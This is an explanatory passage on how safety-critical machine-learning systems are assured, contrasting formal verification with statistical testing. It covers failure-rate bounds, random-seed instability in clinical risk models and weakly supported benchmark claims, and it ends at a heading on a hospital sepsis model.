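# Deterministic Verification and Statistical Validation of AI in Critical Systems

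## Two kinds of evidence that a system is safe

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, such as the flight controls of an airliner, the software in an insulin pump or the brakes of a driverless car. Manufacturers and hospitals now use machine learning in many of these systems. A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples, whereas ordinary software follows rules written by a programmer. Before such a model is relied on, someone has to show that it is safe enough, and the evidence takes two forms. The first is a check that shows whether a stated property holds for every case it covers, as a proof in geometry covers every triangle. The second is an error rate that testers measure on a sample of cases and extend to cases they have not seen.

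Engineers were comparing these two kinds of evidence, mostly for aircraft and nuclear plants, well before neural networks were used in medicine or road vehicles. Much of what they worked out in the early 1990s still holds.

### Verification, validation and the "validation set"

Verification means showing that a system meets its specification, which states what the system must and must not do. Validation means showing that the system does what its users need in its real setting. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a research agenda from the bodies that advise the US government on science, describes the difference as building the system correctly versus building the right system. For example, a lift controller can meet every requirement in its specification, such as opening the doors only at a floor and never while the car moves, and still fail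 validation because the specification doesn't require the doors to stop closing when a hand is in the way. Medical and aviation regulators word these definitions differently.

"Validation" has two other meanings in this field. Clinical validation is evidence from patients that a model's output matches the condition it is meant to find or predict. Health care has traditionally relied on clinical trials and statistical studies for this, according to *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop that Rajeev Alur organised. External validation is a demanding version that tests a model on patients or hospitals whose data was not used to build it.

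In machine learning, a "validation set" is a portion of the data that developers keep out of training and use to tune the model, for instance to decide when to stop training. Because developers keep whichever version scores best on the validation set, that version's score is biased upward. The validation set is part of building the model, and a good result on it establishes neither engineering validation nor clinical validation.

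When a system has learned components, verification as well as validation needs statistical evidence, which has to supply some of the assurance that proof provides in conventional software. Nobody can write down in logic what it takes for a picture to contain a car, so, according to the National Academies, the specification of a learned component is its set of training examples. That specification is always incomplete because no one can collect every possible combination of inputs, and safety then depends on the model behaving sensibly on inputs the examples don't cover. The National Academies conclude that for large networks "verification is forced to rely on testing".

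### A fixed function with an unknown error rate

Developers build a neural network by stochastic optimisation, a search that improves a design through random steps. The network is a very long formula, often with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training starts from random values, picks a few examples at random, adjusts the numbers to reduce the errors on those examples, and repeats this many thousands of times. A number called the random seed fixes the random choices in one training run, and a different seed generally produces a different network. Simulated annealing, an older method, also alters a design at random, keeping the changes that help and, early on, some that hurt, so that it does not get stuck. Every search of this type ends with a design and a score that the search has been pushing up, so someone must check the gain before relying on it.

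A neural network's weights stay fixed once training stops. The same image then always produces the same answer, provided that the computer does its arithmetic in the same order and the operator adds no random choice at the output. Chatbot operators usually do add one. Without it, the network is a deterministic function, but this repeatability has no bearing on whether its answers are right. The National Academies cite an image classifier that had learned to tell bears from dogs largely by the snow in the background. Such a classifier may mislabel a photo of a bear on grass every time it is shown the photo.

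So where does chance enter? Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center, gave the standard answer for software in general. As Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, explain, a program does not wear out. It either meets its specification or fails to, from its first day to its last. But the world feeds it inputs in an order that nobody can predict, and so its failures arrive like random events. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, write the same idea as a sum for a neural network:

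error rate = Σ [N(x) ≠ f(x)] × O(x), taken over all inputs x

N(x) is the network's answer and f(x) is the correct one. The bracket equals 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree, and O(x) is the probability that input x occurs in use. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics, uses the same quantity under the name "probability of failure on demand".

The weights O(x) describe the operating conditions, so the error rate depends on both the network and where it is used. Suppose a network misreads 1% of ordinary scans and 20% of scans that show a metal implant. The same network has an error rate of about 1.4% in a hospital where 2% of patients have implants and 4.8% in one where 20% do. A difference like this between the mix of cases in testing and in use is called a distribution shift. Nobody can compute the sum exactly, because that would require the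 right answer for every possible input, so testers estimate it from a sample.

### Proofs, output checks and guards

A deterministic check always gives the same verdict on the same input and involves no sampling. The broadest kind is a proof over all inputs, which shows whether a property holds for every input in a stated range, either by logic or by trying each case. An output check examines only one answer, before anyone uses it.

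To prove that a program that splits large numbers into two factors works for every number up to some limit, an engineer has to reason about the whole program. Anyone can check a single answer by multiplying the two factors and comparing the product with the original number. This check works even if the program found the factors by random search or with a neural network, so output checks suit the products of stochastic optimisation well. However, passing the check does not show whether the next answer will be correct, and a rejection leaves the user without an answer, perhaps at a bad moment. Many tasks also have no such check. For example, a radiologist cannot use arithmetic to confirm that a network was right to mark a scan as clear.

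A runtime guard applies the same idea during operation. A simple, separately verified component overrides a complex one when the system is about to cross a limit. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) takes as its reference a driverless-car design in which one channel proposes a manoeuvre, a second checks it, and a fallback brings the car to a minimal-risk state if the check fails. The checker in the paper's example is a classifier that can raise false alarms and miss real dangers, so anyone assessing it again needs error rates. A guard can be assessed without statistics only to the extent that its task is simple enough for its correctness to be proved.

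Proofs about the networks themselves remain hard to scale. Existing algorithms can prove some properties of some networks, but Bensalem and colleagues describe them as limited in either the number of neurons they can handle or the number of input dimensions they can let vary.

### The zero-failure bound

When a system passes every test, what failure rate can it still have? Let p be the chance of failure in one trial, and suppose the trials are independent, so that the result of one does not affect the chances in another. The chance of n clean trials in a row is then (1 − p)^n. A large p makes a long clean run very unlikely. The conventional 95% upper limit is the value of p at which the chance of a clean run has fallen to 5%:

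(1 − p)^n = 0.05, and so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so the limit is p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, trace it to the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit, a standard exact method. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged fellow surgeons reporting series of operations without a death to use it for n above 30. At n = 30 the rule gives 10%, close to the exact limit of 9.5%.

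A clean record can be weak evidence of safety. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging that has caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule gives an upper limit of 3/167, or 1.8%. The old agent was known to cause such reactions in 0.15% of patients, so the new agent's record doesn't rule out a risk twelve times as high.

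The 95% figure describes how severe the test was. If the true failure rate were above the limit, a clean run this long would have happened at most 5% of the time, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. People often misread the figure as the probability that the rate is below the limit. To compute that probability, an assessor must also say how plausible each possible rate was before the test.

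The rule also gives the number of test cases needed to support a target error rate. For a rate of at most 1 in 10,000, the exact formula gives 29,956 cases without a failure, or about 30,000. A single failure raises the requirement to roughly 47,000. Repairing the fault produces a new system, so cases run before the repair do not count towards its total.

For a machine that runs continuously, testers count hours of operation instead of trials. Showing that it fails no more than once per billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour) takes about 3 billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one copy of the system, or 340 years for a thousand copies running in parallel.

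### Why testing alone cannot reach the rarest failures

The figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from civil aviation, where it is the usual limit on the probability of a catastrophic failure condition per hour of flight. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) defend this target as reasonable. A system that just meets it still has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over a 30-year life, and each aircraft carries many critical systems. But they argued that nobody could show that complex software had met the target. Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion that year, quoting earlier work by Littlewood in support. They considered a system allowed to fail with probability 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. Its first failure would take over 1.1 million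 years on average to appear with one copy under test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

The two papers examine ways an engineer might try to get around this arithmetic. One is to find bugs, fix them and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli did so with data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to under 0.001 as six bugs were removed. If the trend held, the program would reach the required level after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the returns diminish sharply because the faults that cause frequent failures are found first, and those that remain cause failures more and more rarely. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

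Another hope is redundancy, in which three teams write the program separately and the three versions vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases. Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence allows. A feasible test also cannot establish independence where it matters. In an example from Butler and Finelli, single versions fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and joint failures occur at 10⁻⁷ per hour. A hundred years of testing would probably reveal no joint failures, and an assessor who took that as proof of independence would claim a failure rate some 300 times lower than the true one.

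Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run quickly on each input. At a tenth of a second per test, a system that gets one input an hour would need about 32 years of testing, one that gets an input a day 16 months, and one that gets an input a month 16 days. They set such systems aside because they were writing about real-time control, but a medical model that scores one patient at a time is much closer to this description than a flight computer is. They also mention that someone has to establish whether each answer was right, which may take longer than running the program for a flight computer and may take a biopsy or a year of waiting for a diagnosis.

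Littlewood and Strigini add a calculation that starts from the observer's beliefs. An observer who knows nothing about a system beforehand, and has watched it run for t₀ hours without failure, should put the chance that it survives a further t hours at t₀/(t₀ + t). This chance is one half when t equals t₀, so the observer must have seen a billion hours without failure to give the system even odds of surviving another billion.

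A design may well achieve 10⁻⁹, but both papers claim that nobody would know it until the product had been in service for a very long time.

### Prior evidence and lower targets

Few assessors start from complete ignorance. In the contrast-agent example, doctors already knew the old agent's record. Winkler and colleagues express such knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible rates before the new data arrive. Their prior has an average of 0.15% and gives a 95% chance that the new agent's rate is under 0.75%. After 167 clean patients, the 95% limit is 0.11%, compared with 1.8% without the prior.

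They also warn against choosing pessimistic estimates just to be safe. The newborn daughter of one of the three was the first to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the cautious rule-of-three limit as the false-positive rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, while their best estimate of the rate gave 5.3%. The cautious limit assumes more false positives, so it lowered the estimate of the child's risk.

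Software assessors have a harder time finding priors they can defend. Littlewood and Strigini consider how much confidence to place in a development method that has always succeeded before. After n successes in n projects, an observer with no other knowledge should expect the next project to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, this probability is 11/12, so the next product still has a one in twelve chance of missing its target.

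Zhao and colleagues answer with a method they call conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the part of a prior that he or she can justify: confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some engineering goal ε. The method then finds, among all the priors that fit this statement, the one that gives the least favourable result. For n clean trials and a required rate p, the worst case puts the good possibilities exactly at ε and the bad ones just above p, so that

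confidence = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

The requirement is again 1 in 10,000, and the assessor is 90% confident beforehand that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000. About 8,300 failure-free cases are then enough for 95% confidence that the system meets the requirement, compared with 30,000 under the rule of three. With a prior confidence of only 50%, about 32,700 cases are needed, so the prior does not reduce the testing. For a requirement of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, 90% prior confidence that the rate is at most 10⁻¹⁰ cuts the test from 340,000 years to about 95,000, which is still impractical. Zhao and colleagues accept that some targets will stay out of reach.

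Zhao and colleagues suggest that a prior confidence of 90% could come from safety monitors, which have a simple job, such as stopping a vehicle, and which engineers can verify by conventional means. An assessor may even assign some probability to conventional software having no faults. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that this makes sense for a neural network, whose failures are "too easy to find". If they are right, most of the prior confidence has to come from the simpler parts around the network.

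The other option is to require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite a guideline for British nuclear plants that forbids assuming safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Separate and redundant protection has to provide any further reliability the plant needs. The first worked example has the same target of one in 10,000, and a simulator can feasibly run its 30,000 realistic demands. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back at their paper and objected to readers who had taken 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ from it as a fixed limit. They said the limit depends on the system and the evidence people can gather, and that cheap computing had already changed it. They also suggested that some systems could enter service under a less strict target, which makes the decision an open political one about acceptable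 risk. Bishop and colleagues have since developed a staged version of this for driverless cars, called "confidence bootstrapping", in which each period of safe operation justifies the next, somewhat larger deployment. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) reports their argument that this practice is inevitable because claims that a vehicle is safe enough have a real chance of being wrong.

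### What each kind of evidence takes for granted

The rule of three holds only if the sample represents the operating conditions. Testers can work towards this by collecting cases from many sites and seasons, but they cannot fully confirm it in advance. For example, they have to test a detector of unfamiliar objects on objects that somebody thought of, and the National Academies state that no one can check before deployment whether those resemble the ones it will encounter.

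Independence is often doubtful too. A car's safety monitor makes successive decisions about nearly the same scene, and Salako and Muhammad call the independence assumption "only approximate, at best". *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that if an assessor has weak prior evidence and allows for dependence between tests, more tests without failure can lower the confidence that a cautious analysis supports. This is probably because a very long run without failure would also occur if each test largely repeated the last.

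Someone also has to know the right answers and record them in enough detail. If a monitor brakes and no accident follows, that does not show that braking was necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it. Salako and Muhammad also study logs that record failures without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers. Even a cautious assessor can reach a dangerously optimistic claim from such logs. Simulation makes very large tests practical, but as Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011, the main doubt is then about the test equipment and the program that decides which answers count as correct.

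A proof covers every input in its range, so it needs no representative sample, but it does need a correct specification and an accurate model of the system. Littlewood and Strigini describe two weaknesses of proofs. The first is that the proof itself may contain a mistake, whether a person or a program wrote it, though they expected better tools to reduce that risk greatly. The second, which is harder to eliminate, is that a proof concerns a formal description of the product and its environment, and the real product may differ from that description. In image recognition, for example, a network can have a proven robustness property and still fail in fog. Much of the work on provable robustness covers small changes to individual pixel values, whereas *Science of Safe AI* points out that the disturbances cameras meet in practice are rain, fog and objects that people have altered.

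It is possible to put the two sets of doubts on one scale. Write A for everything an argument assumes. If the assessor supposes, pessimistically, that the system fails whenever A is false, then

probability of failure ≤ probability of failure if A holds + probability that A is false

A correct proof makes the probability of failure zero when its assumptions hold, but the assumptions may be wrong. If there is one chance in a thousand that the specification leaves out something that matters, the proof alone cannot show that the probability of failure is below one in a thousand. The same limit applies to a test of 30,000 cases with no failures, which also assumes that the sample is representative.

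Estimates of that second term are hard to find. In the workshop slides *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) remarked that the expensive analyses behind claims of very improbable accidents are "so often wrong". For proofs, the obvious statistic would be how often a proved property later turned out to be false, but Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting it.

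## A heart-attack risk model trained a hundred times

After a heart attack, a risk model can estimate a patient's chance of dying within 30 days, and doctors can use the estimate to decide on treatment and monitoring. Developers commonly judge such a model by the average performance of one trained version on a test set. In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) trained each of several models 100 times and compared the 100 resulting risk estimates for each patient.

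### The experiment and its two measures

The models were logistic regressions and neural networks. Logistic regression multiplies each of a patient's measurements by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. A neural network passes the measurements through layers of adjustable units and can represent much more complicated relationships. Miller and Blume first tried both on simulated patients, whose true risk is known. Each simulated patient had five measurements, of which three affected the outcome and two were noise. The plain logistic model had 6 adjustable numbers, and a version that also used squares and products of the measurements had 21. A network with one hidden layer had 281, and a network with two had 33,841.

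Miller and Blume retrained the model in two sets of 100. In one set, they drew a new group of patients for each version. In the other, they used the same patients for every version and changed only the random seed. They ran both sets with 500 and with 5,000 training patients, and tested every version on the same 10,000 people.

Their first measure is the width of a patient's predicted-risk interval:

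width = Q(97.5%) − Q(2.5%)

Here Q(97.5%) is the value that 97.5% of the patient's 100 predicted risks fall below, and Q(2.5%) is the value that 2.5% fall below. If the middle 95 or so of the predictions run from 30% to 56%, the width is 26 points. The second measure, the flip rate, applies when doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk reaches some threshold. It is the share of all pairs of versions that disagree about treating the patient. If k of B versions recommend treatment, then

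flip rate = 2k(B − k) / [B(B − 1)]

With 100 versions, the flip rate reaches its maximum of 0.505 when they split 50 to 50. A rate of 0.40 is therefore high and corresponds to a split of 73 to 27.

### New patients compared with new seeds

The models were almost equally good by the usual standard of average accuracy. Their accuracy ranged from 72.4% to 73.8% with 500 newly drawn training patients, and was 74.0% or 74.1% for all of them with 5,000. The predictions for individual patients varied far more. The table shows how widely these predictions varied, in percentage points, for simulated patients with a true risk of 40–50%, just below the treatment threshold of about 53%.

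| Model | 500 patients, redrawn | 500 patients, new seed only | 5,000 patients, redrawn | 5,000 patients, new seed only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, exact solver | 26.0 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Logistic regression, stochastic training | 24.0 | 8.3 | 11.4 | 10.5 |
| Logistic regression with squares and products, exact solver | 40.7 | 0 | 13.0 | 0 |
| Network, one hidden layer | 38.9 | 10.7 | 12.8 | 6.9 |
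| Network, two hidden layers | 49.1 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 9.3 |

Miller and Blume's figures for 500 patients do not support their conclusion that, for large models, changing only the seed can make individual predictions vary about as much as redrawing the whole training set. The two-layer network's width was 14 points with new seeds and 49 with new patients, and its flip rates were 0.062 and 0.398. The conclusion fits better at 5,000 patients, where the widths were 9 and 15 points and the flip rates 0.069 and 0.155. For this network, ten times as much data reduced the width from new patients by about two-thirds, as sampling theory predicts, but reduced the width from new seeds by only about a third, and the flip rate from new seeds did not fall. In all three models with stochastic training, the seed mattered more relative to the choice of patients when the training set was larger. In the logistic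 one, the width from new seeds grew.

The plain logistic model provides the best support for the claim. When Miller and Blume fitted it to 5,000 patients by stochastic training, changing only the seed gave a width of 10.5 points. With an exact solver, the width was 8.1 points when the patients changed and zero when only the seed changed. A model with six adjustable numbers is hardly too flexible, so the variation between seeds must come from the fitting method.

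The researchers recommend choosing the more constrained model when two models perform equally well. Their simulation somewhat favours this advice because they generated the outcomes from a logistic model, although the fitted models didn't match it perfectly. More data improved stability more than a simpler model did. The two-layer network trained on 5,000 patients was more stable than the plain logistic model trained on 500. Stability is no use without accuracy, since a model that gives every patient the same risk has a width of zero.

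### The GUSTO-I patients

Miller and Blume then used data from real patients in GUSTO-I, an international trial that compared four clot-dissolving treatments for heart attack. About 7% of the patients died within 30 days, and the treatment threshold was also about 7%. A logistic model with 9 adjustable numbers and a two-layer network with 34,381 again had nearly the same scores, and both were 92–93% accurate.

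That accuracy means little, since predicting that everyone survives would also be right 93% of the time. Log loss, which penalises a model for giving a low probability to what happened, is more informative. The models scored between 0.21 and 0.23, where lower is better, and giving every patient a 7% risk of death would score about 0.25. The two models were similar on average, but neither measure shows that they were equally good at identifying the patients who died.

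The network's predictions for individual patients varied much more than the logistic model's, but the variation was largest among high-risk patients, far above the threshold. If one version gives a patient a 30% risk and another gives 50%, the recommendation is treatment either way. Fewer decisions therefore flipped than the widths alone would suggest. The simulation had the same pattern away from its threshold. With 500 redrawn patients, the two-layer network gave people with a true risk of 10–20% an average width of 32 points but a flip rate of only 0.002. Miller and Blume add that a doctor may still use the number itself, for example to judge how seriously ill someone is, and a 20-point variation then matters even if the treatment stays the same.

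Other groups have found the same effect in data sets besides GUSTO-I. In *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning*, Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues (2022) retrained models on the same electronic health records and got significantly different results for individual patients, while the overall scores stayed stable. Checks that cover only overall scores can miss this. *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms* (2026), a heart-transplant study, converted complex models into nomograms, which are charts for working out a patient's risk by hand. Across three seeds, the score for how well the nomograms ranked patients by risk varied by at most 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, far less than the statistical uncertainty of about 0.040. Yet one of the nomograms had between 19 and 26 terms, depending on the seed.

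### Underspecification

Equally accurate models can disagree about a patient if their training procedure is underspecified. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, use this term for a procedure that can return many different models that perform equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. Nothing in the procedure favours one of these models over another, so the seed and other arbitrary choices determine which one the developers get.

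Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, measured how many cases this affects in medical imaging. They trained 1,500 networks on five kinds of images, with 50 seeds for each combination of network design and data set. The 50 networks differed only in the starting weights of their last layer. At least two of the 50 disagreed on 1.2% of the test images in the steadiest combination, which classified blood cells, and on 50% in the least steady, which classified breast ultrasounds. The ultrasound networks had only 546 training images, compared with about 12,000 for blood cells.

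The results of Lockfisch and colleagues also qualify Miller and Blume's preference for small models. The team compared a network with 5.3 million adjustable numbers to a related one with 19.5 million. On breast ultrasound, the larger network was 4.4 points more accurate, and the share of images on which all 50 versions agreed rose by 12.8 points. Where the larger network was no more accurate, stability barely changed. But both networks had far more adjustable numbers than training images, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if a hospital replaced a six-number formula with a network.

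Underspecification does the most damage on inputs unlike the training data. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, changing only the seed in the last stage of training. The versions performed alike on photographs from familiar cameras, but their scores varied more on a camera type missing from the training data. Some extra variation was expected because that test had only 287 photographs, but the team calculated that chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time. The evidence for skin conditions was weaker. Accuracy varied more between versions within some skin types than overall, but sampling noise could explain the extra variation for most of those types.

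The team also studied a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records, using data on 703,782 patients. They shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. These changes should have had little effect on the predictions of a model that had learned only physiology. Instead, many decisions changed in both of the versions they compared, which differed only in their random seed. The number of changed decisions differed between the versions, and the changes were mostly for different patients and times. The seed had partly determined how much each version relied on hospital routine, such as when staff order blood tests.

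### Is a one-point gain real?

The same uncertainty affects claims that a new model beats an old one. In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) reviewed 347 papers from a leading 2023 conference on medical imaging. Of these, 126 covered classification, such as deciding whether a scan shows a tumour, and 221 covered segmentation, which means outlining a tumour or an organ. More than 80% claimed to outperform earlier methods, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers tested whether the difference was statistically significant. The median gain over the second-best method was one percentage point of accuracy for classification and 0.01 for segmentation on the Dice score, which measures the overlap between two outlines from 0 to 1. The median test set had 500 images for classification and 62 for segmentation.

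Of the 347 papers, 43 on classification and 131 on segmentation reported enough data for the team to estimate the probability that the second-ranked method was really at least as good as the first. This probability exceeded 5% in 86% of these classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers. In those cases the evidence was too weak to rule out a tie or a reversal at the usual standard, although the claims were not necessarily false. By the team's definition the probability can never exceed 50%, and it was above 30% in 58% of the classification papers.

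The result for classification depends on the images that exactly one of the two models gets right. Suppose a new model scores 90% and an old one 89% on 500 images, a difference of five images. If the two models never fail on the same image, only the new model is right on 55 images and only the old model is right on 50. The team's formula gives a 31% probability that the new model is no better. If instead only the new model is right on six images and only the old model is right on one, the probability is 3.5%, although the scores are the same.

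Christodoulou and colleagues did not have results for individual images, so they had to assume how often both models were right. They used 67%, the median in their own tests on 12 other tasks. But two models that score 90% and 89% must both be right on at least 79% of the images. When 67% was too low to be possible, the team used the nearest possible value, which here means assuming that the models never fail together. That is pessimistic, since models tend to fail on the same hard images, but it makes little difference in this example. With the higher figure of 83% from the team's sensitivity analysis, the probability falls only from 31% to 27%.

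The team calculated that confirming a gain of 0.01 takes at least eight times the median number of test images for classification, or about 4,000, and ten times the median for segmentation, or about 620. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) argue in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* that even this is not enough, because the calculation omits variation between random seeds. They assumed that each method's true score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of one point, so the difference between two methods has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points however many images there are. Even with an unlimited test set, a one-point gain would then have a 24% chance of being a tie or a reversal. In their simulations, gains had to exceed three points to be convincing.

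That is probably too pessimistic for large test sets. Sanchez and colleagues took their figure of one point from earlier studies with test sets of only 16 to 188 images, where scores vary widely by chance. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) shows that if a method makes errors at rate e on a two-class task and every run is truly equally good, the scores of different runs on the same n test images have a variance of about e/(2n). For a 10% error rate and 100 images, the standard deviation is 2.2 points. The comparison is rough because the earlier studies used scores other than accuracy, but much of the variation attributed to seeds may have come from the small test sets. Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overestimated the problem for large test sets.

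Weakly supported claims are also common outside medicine. *Position* (Oh, 2026) examined ten public benchmarks that rank models by average score over many tasks or data sets. For each pair of top models, Oh checked whether the gap was more than negligible compared with the variation between tasks, whether the leader won on more than 60% of the tasks, and whether it stayed ahead when up to a fifth of the tasks were removed. More than half of the comparisons failed at least one check. On a benchmark of 57 school and professional subjects, failures were most common among the ten highest-ranked models, for which claims of a new record are most likely.

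### The best of twenty models

Christodoulou and colleagues used the scores as published. They could not know how many models a team had tried before publishing the best one, and this selection by itself creates an apparent gain.

Suppose a team trains 20 models that are all truly 90% accurate and tests each on 500 images. A single score has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500) = 0.0134, or 1.34 points. Among 20 independent draws from a bell curve, the highest lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The top-scoring model therefore looks 1.87 × 1.34 = 2.5 points better than it is, and the team reports an accuracy of about 92.5%. This spurious gain is well over twice the median gain in the 2023 papers.

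The calculation assumes that the 20 models err independently. When they all take the same test, they tend to find the same images hard, and their scores rise and fall together. If the correlation between any two scores is ρ, then

apparent gain from selection = 1.87 × 1.34 × √(1 − ρ) points

If the models make exactly the same mistakes, ρ is 1 and picking the best gains nothing. For ordinary training runs, Jordan's formula gives a standard deviation between runs of √(0.1/1,000), or 1.0 point, so the best of 20 looks about 1.9 points better than it is.

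Jordan tested whether random seeds that score well on some test data also score well on other test data. He trained a network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and split the 10,000 test photographs into two halves. The runs that scored in the top quarter on one half scored only 0.02 points above the average run on the other half, so choosing the best seed was almost useless. He estimated that the runs' true accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.03 points, compared with 0.15 points for their scores on the full test set. Lockfisch and colleagues similarly found that a medical network's score on the validation set was a poor predictor of its score on the test set.

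Jordan found two exceptions. When he adapted BERT-Large, an early language model, to a new task, some runs went badly wrong, so choosing a good run brought a real improvement. The other exception was distribution shift. Networks trained on ordinary photographs had nearly equal true accuracy on new photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.03 points, but differed much more on sketches of the same kinds of objects, with a standard deviation of 0.26 points. This agrees with the results for the unfamiliar camera and suggests that the choice of seed may matter once the inputs change, even if it made no difference in the original test.

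### Deterministic and statistical remedies

The simplest deterministic remedy is to fix the seed. If the hardware and software also do their arithmetic in the same order, anyone who repeats the training gets the same network. This helps developers find bugs and lets an inspector confirm that a hospital is running the model that was tested. But the result is just as arbitrary. With 500 training patients, a patient near the threshold could get risks about 14 points apart from two seeds that nobody had any reason to choose between. With a fixed seed, the patient always gets the same one of these risks, and without the other 99 versions, nobody sees that the answer could have been different. Jordan confirmed an earlier finding that changing even a single bit in a network's starting weights can produce as much variation as a new seed, although this depends on the length of training.

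Fitting a convex model with an exact solver removes the dependence on the seed. In a convex problem, every downhill path leads to the same lowest error, and with the mild penalty on large weights that Miller and Blume used, only one set of weights achieves it. Their plain logistic regression is such a model, so its widths were zero when only the seed changed. An exact solver continues until it reaches that solution to within a tiny tolerance, whereas stochastic training may stop at a slightly different point each time. The solution still depends on the training patients, and redrawing 500 of them gave the same model a width of 26 points.

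Developers can also rule out some unwanted models by building in a constraint. A monotonic constraint makes it impossible for the predicted risk to fall when a chosen input rises and everything else stays the same. In plain logistic regression, the input's weight just has to be zero or positive, and some networks can be built to guarantee the property too. It then holds for every patient and every seed, which no sample of test cases could establish. But the constraint has to be medically correct. It would be wrong for blood pressure if both very low and very high readings are dangerous. It also doesn't determine how much the risk rises, so two models can satisfy it and still disagree about a patient. D'Amour and colleagues recommend adding requirements specific to the application and expect that these need not reduce ordinary accuracy. When they removed the time of day from the kidney model's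 inputs, it performed just as well on the standard test.

One statistical remedy is to average models trained with different random seeds. The average of 25 independent runs varies about a fifth as much as a single run, so the two-layer network's 14 points of variation would shrink to about 3. Nearly all of the 49 points from redrawing the patients would remain, because every run in the average learns from the same patients. D'Amour and colleagues warn that averaging may not help under new conditions, since some of the averaged models may rely on the wrong features.

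Lockfisch and colleagues tried a stricter version in which up to ten networks had to give the same answer, and a doctor would review the remaining cases. This generally made the answers more accurate and more stable, but it left some patients without an automatic answer. On chest X-rays, the networks sometimes gave the same wrong diagnosis. The agreement rule is a deterministic output check, but finding out how often a unanimous answer is wrong requires comparing the answers with correct diagnoses.

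To show that a reported gain is real, the team has to choose its model first and then test it on new cases. Neither averaging nor a fixed seed can show this. The model that scored 92.5% as the best of 20 would average 90% on sets of 500 new images, and 95% of the time its score would fall within about 2.6 points of 90%. To confirm a one-point advantage over an older model, the team would need to run both on several thousand new images and count those that only one of them gets right. If the team then picks another model because of the result, those images have become part of the selection, and the team needs new ones to test its next claim.

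## A hospital sepsis alert tested at new hospitals

Miller and Blume tested their heart-attack models on patients from the same source as the training data. A hospital that buys a model needs to know whether the model works on the hospital's own patients, who may be sicker than those in the training data or treated differently. A well-documented case is the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, also occur in many other illnesses.

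Epic Systems sells the electronic record software that more than half of US hospitals use. It released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model is a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. Every 15 minutes, it scores each patient from 0 to 100 and raises an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital sets. Epic had developed the model on records of more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to the trade magazine Healthcare Innovation.

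### The Michigan test

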